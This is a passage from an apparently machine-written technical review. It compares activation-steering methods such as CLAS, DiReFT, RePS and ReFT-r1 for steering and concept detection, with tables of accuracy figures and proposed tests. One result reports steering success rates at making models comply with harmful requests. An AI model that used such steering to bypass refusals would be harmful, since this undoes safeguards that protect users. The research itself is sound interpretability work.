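| Avoiding repetition | 53.5 | 31.5 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| Elaborate vocabulary | 75.0 | 0.3 | 70.3 | 7.0 |
| Short summaries | 24.0 | −3.8 | 33.0 | 5.8 |

For the first three tasks, a random direction works about as well as the probe's once its strength can vary. The label on d can't explain this success, since a random direction has no meaning to label. The trained parameters c and b must contain most of what the model needs for the task, and nobody has labeled c. For vocabulary and summaries, the direction matters, so its label partly explains why the steering works.

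The random directions also undermine the mechanism claim. If a random direction at every layer can produce step-by-step arithmetic, steering successfully with a meaningful direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction for this purpose. The second premise therefore holds for auditing and partly for naming, but not for detection.

### What training for steering does to detection

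In CLAS, a probe supplies the direction. Methods such as RePS choose the direction for its effect on the output, which could make it a worse detector. Hsu and colleagues tested this for rank-1 DiReFT and LoRA. They projected each prompt's last token onto the trained direction, fitted a simple classifier to the resulting number, and measured its accuracy on other prompts, where guessing would score about 50%.

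| Model | Probe direction | LoRA direction | DiReFT direction | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.0 | 69.8 | 68.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.1 | 70.6 | 68.9 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.1 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 68.4 |

These are averages over all layers. The trained directions beat random ones by only 2 to 6 points. At the best layer for each task, even random directions were 87% to 95% accurate, so a high score at one selected layer is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept.

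The DiReFT and probe directions were also nearly perpendicular. On Llama-3.1-8B, their average absolute cosine similarity was between 0.01 and 0.03 on most tasks, compared with about 0.012 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

This is good evidence that a direction can steer well and detect badly, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of RePS or ReFT-r1. DiReFT has one vector for reading the hidden state and another for writing to it, and the test used only the writing vector. Training doesn't require that vector to detect anything. The test prompts also differed from the training responses. In the programming task, for example, the classifier had to tell requests for C++ from requests for Python, while DiReFT had learned to write C++.

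The supervised steering vector (SSV) in *AxBench* detected concepts well without a detection term in its loss, but it hardly steered at all. So although its detection result seems to contradict the DiReFT result, it doesn't show what happens to detection when a vector steers well.

The main experiments on RePS measure steering and suppression, not detection. The later comparisons by Bao and colleagues, Heyman and Vandeputte, and Yang and colleagues also focus on the text that a steered model writes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) plans to measure AUROC for directions that it also uses for steering, but it gets those directions from probes. So the trade-off between steering and detection appears to be unmeasured for RePS, the strongest rank-1 objective. The negative half of the RePS loss might help detection, but it has little weight.

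Testing whether stronger steering reduces interpretability would take little work, because AxBench already has labelled texts for each concept and scoring a token takes one dot product. A fair test would involve training RePS and ReFT-r1 vectors for the same concepts and layer, with equal tuning, and reporting AUROC for concept detection alongside the steering score.

The evidence of a conflict between steering and detection is more direct for vectors that need no steering-based training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions between a difference of means and a discriminant, which adjusts that difference for how the hidden states vary. It holds side effects fixed, so a direction can't score better just by doing more damage. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best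 direction for detection was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Every direction in that comparison has rank 1, so greater flexibility can't be the cause of the conflict. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was, but some adjustment for irrelevant variation may still help, so the result doesn't rule out filters like that of Xenos and colleagues.

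### Whether a readable direction prevents overfitting

Interpretability might even make steering stronger. When a method has only a few examples, restricting it to an interpretable direction could stop it from fitting accidental features of those examples. CLAS can be used to test this, because its edit is a rank-1 DiReFT edit with the writing direction frozen.

With ten training responses, CLAS beat DiReFT by an average of 11.0 points across the four models and eleven tasks. The lead fell to 0.4 points with 100 responses and was 1.5 points with 450. A restriction that prevents overfitting should help most when data are scarce, as it did here.

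However, much of CLAS's lead over DiReFT at ten examples comes from a single task, getting the model to comply with harmful requests. DiReFT scored 0% on it with every model, while CLAS scored between 65% and 88%. Without that task, CLAS's average lead is 4.0 points, and DiReFT is ahead on the smallest model. CLAS also had 50 to 200 labelled prompts that DiReFT didn't use, and this extra information may be why it did better.

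The random directions help to separate these explanations because they restrict training as much as the probe's direction does but contain no information about the concept. With ten examples, CLAS averaged about 62% with random directions drawn from a normal distribution and 79% with the probe's directions, while DiReFT averaged 68%. The benefit therefore comes from freezing a direction that the labelled prompts have made informative, rather than from freezing alone.

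ReFT-r1 restricts its vector differently, by training it to detect the concept as well as to steer. There is no sign that this protects it when data are scarce. When Yang and colleagues trained on 24 examples per concept, ReFT-r1's steering score rose only about half as much as RePS's, although the steering factors may not have suited such small training sets.
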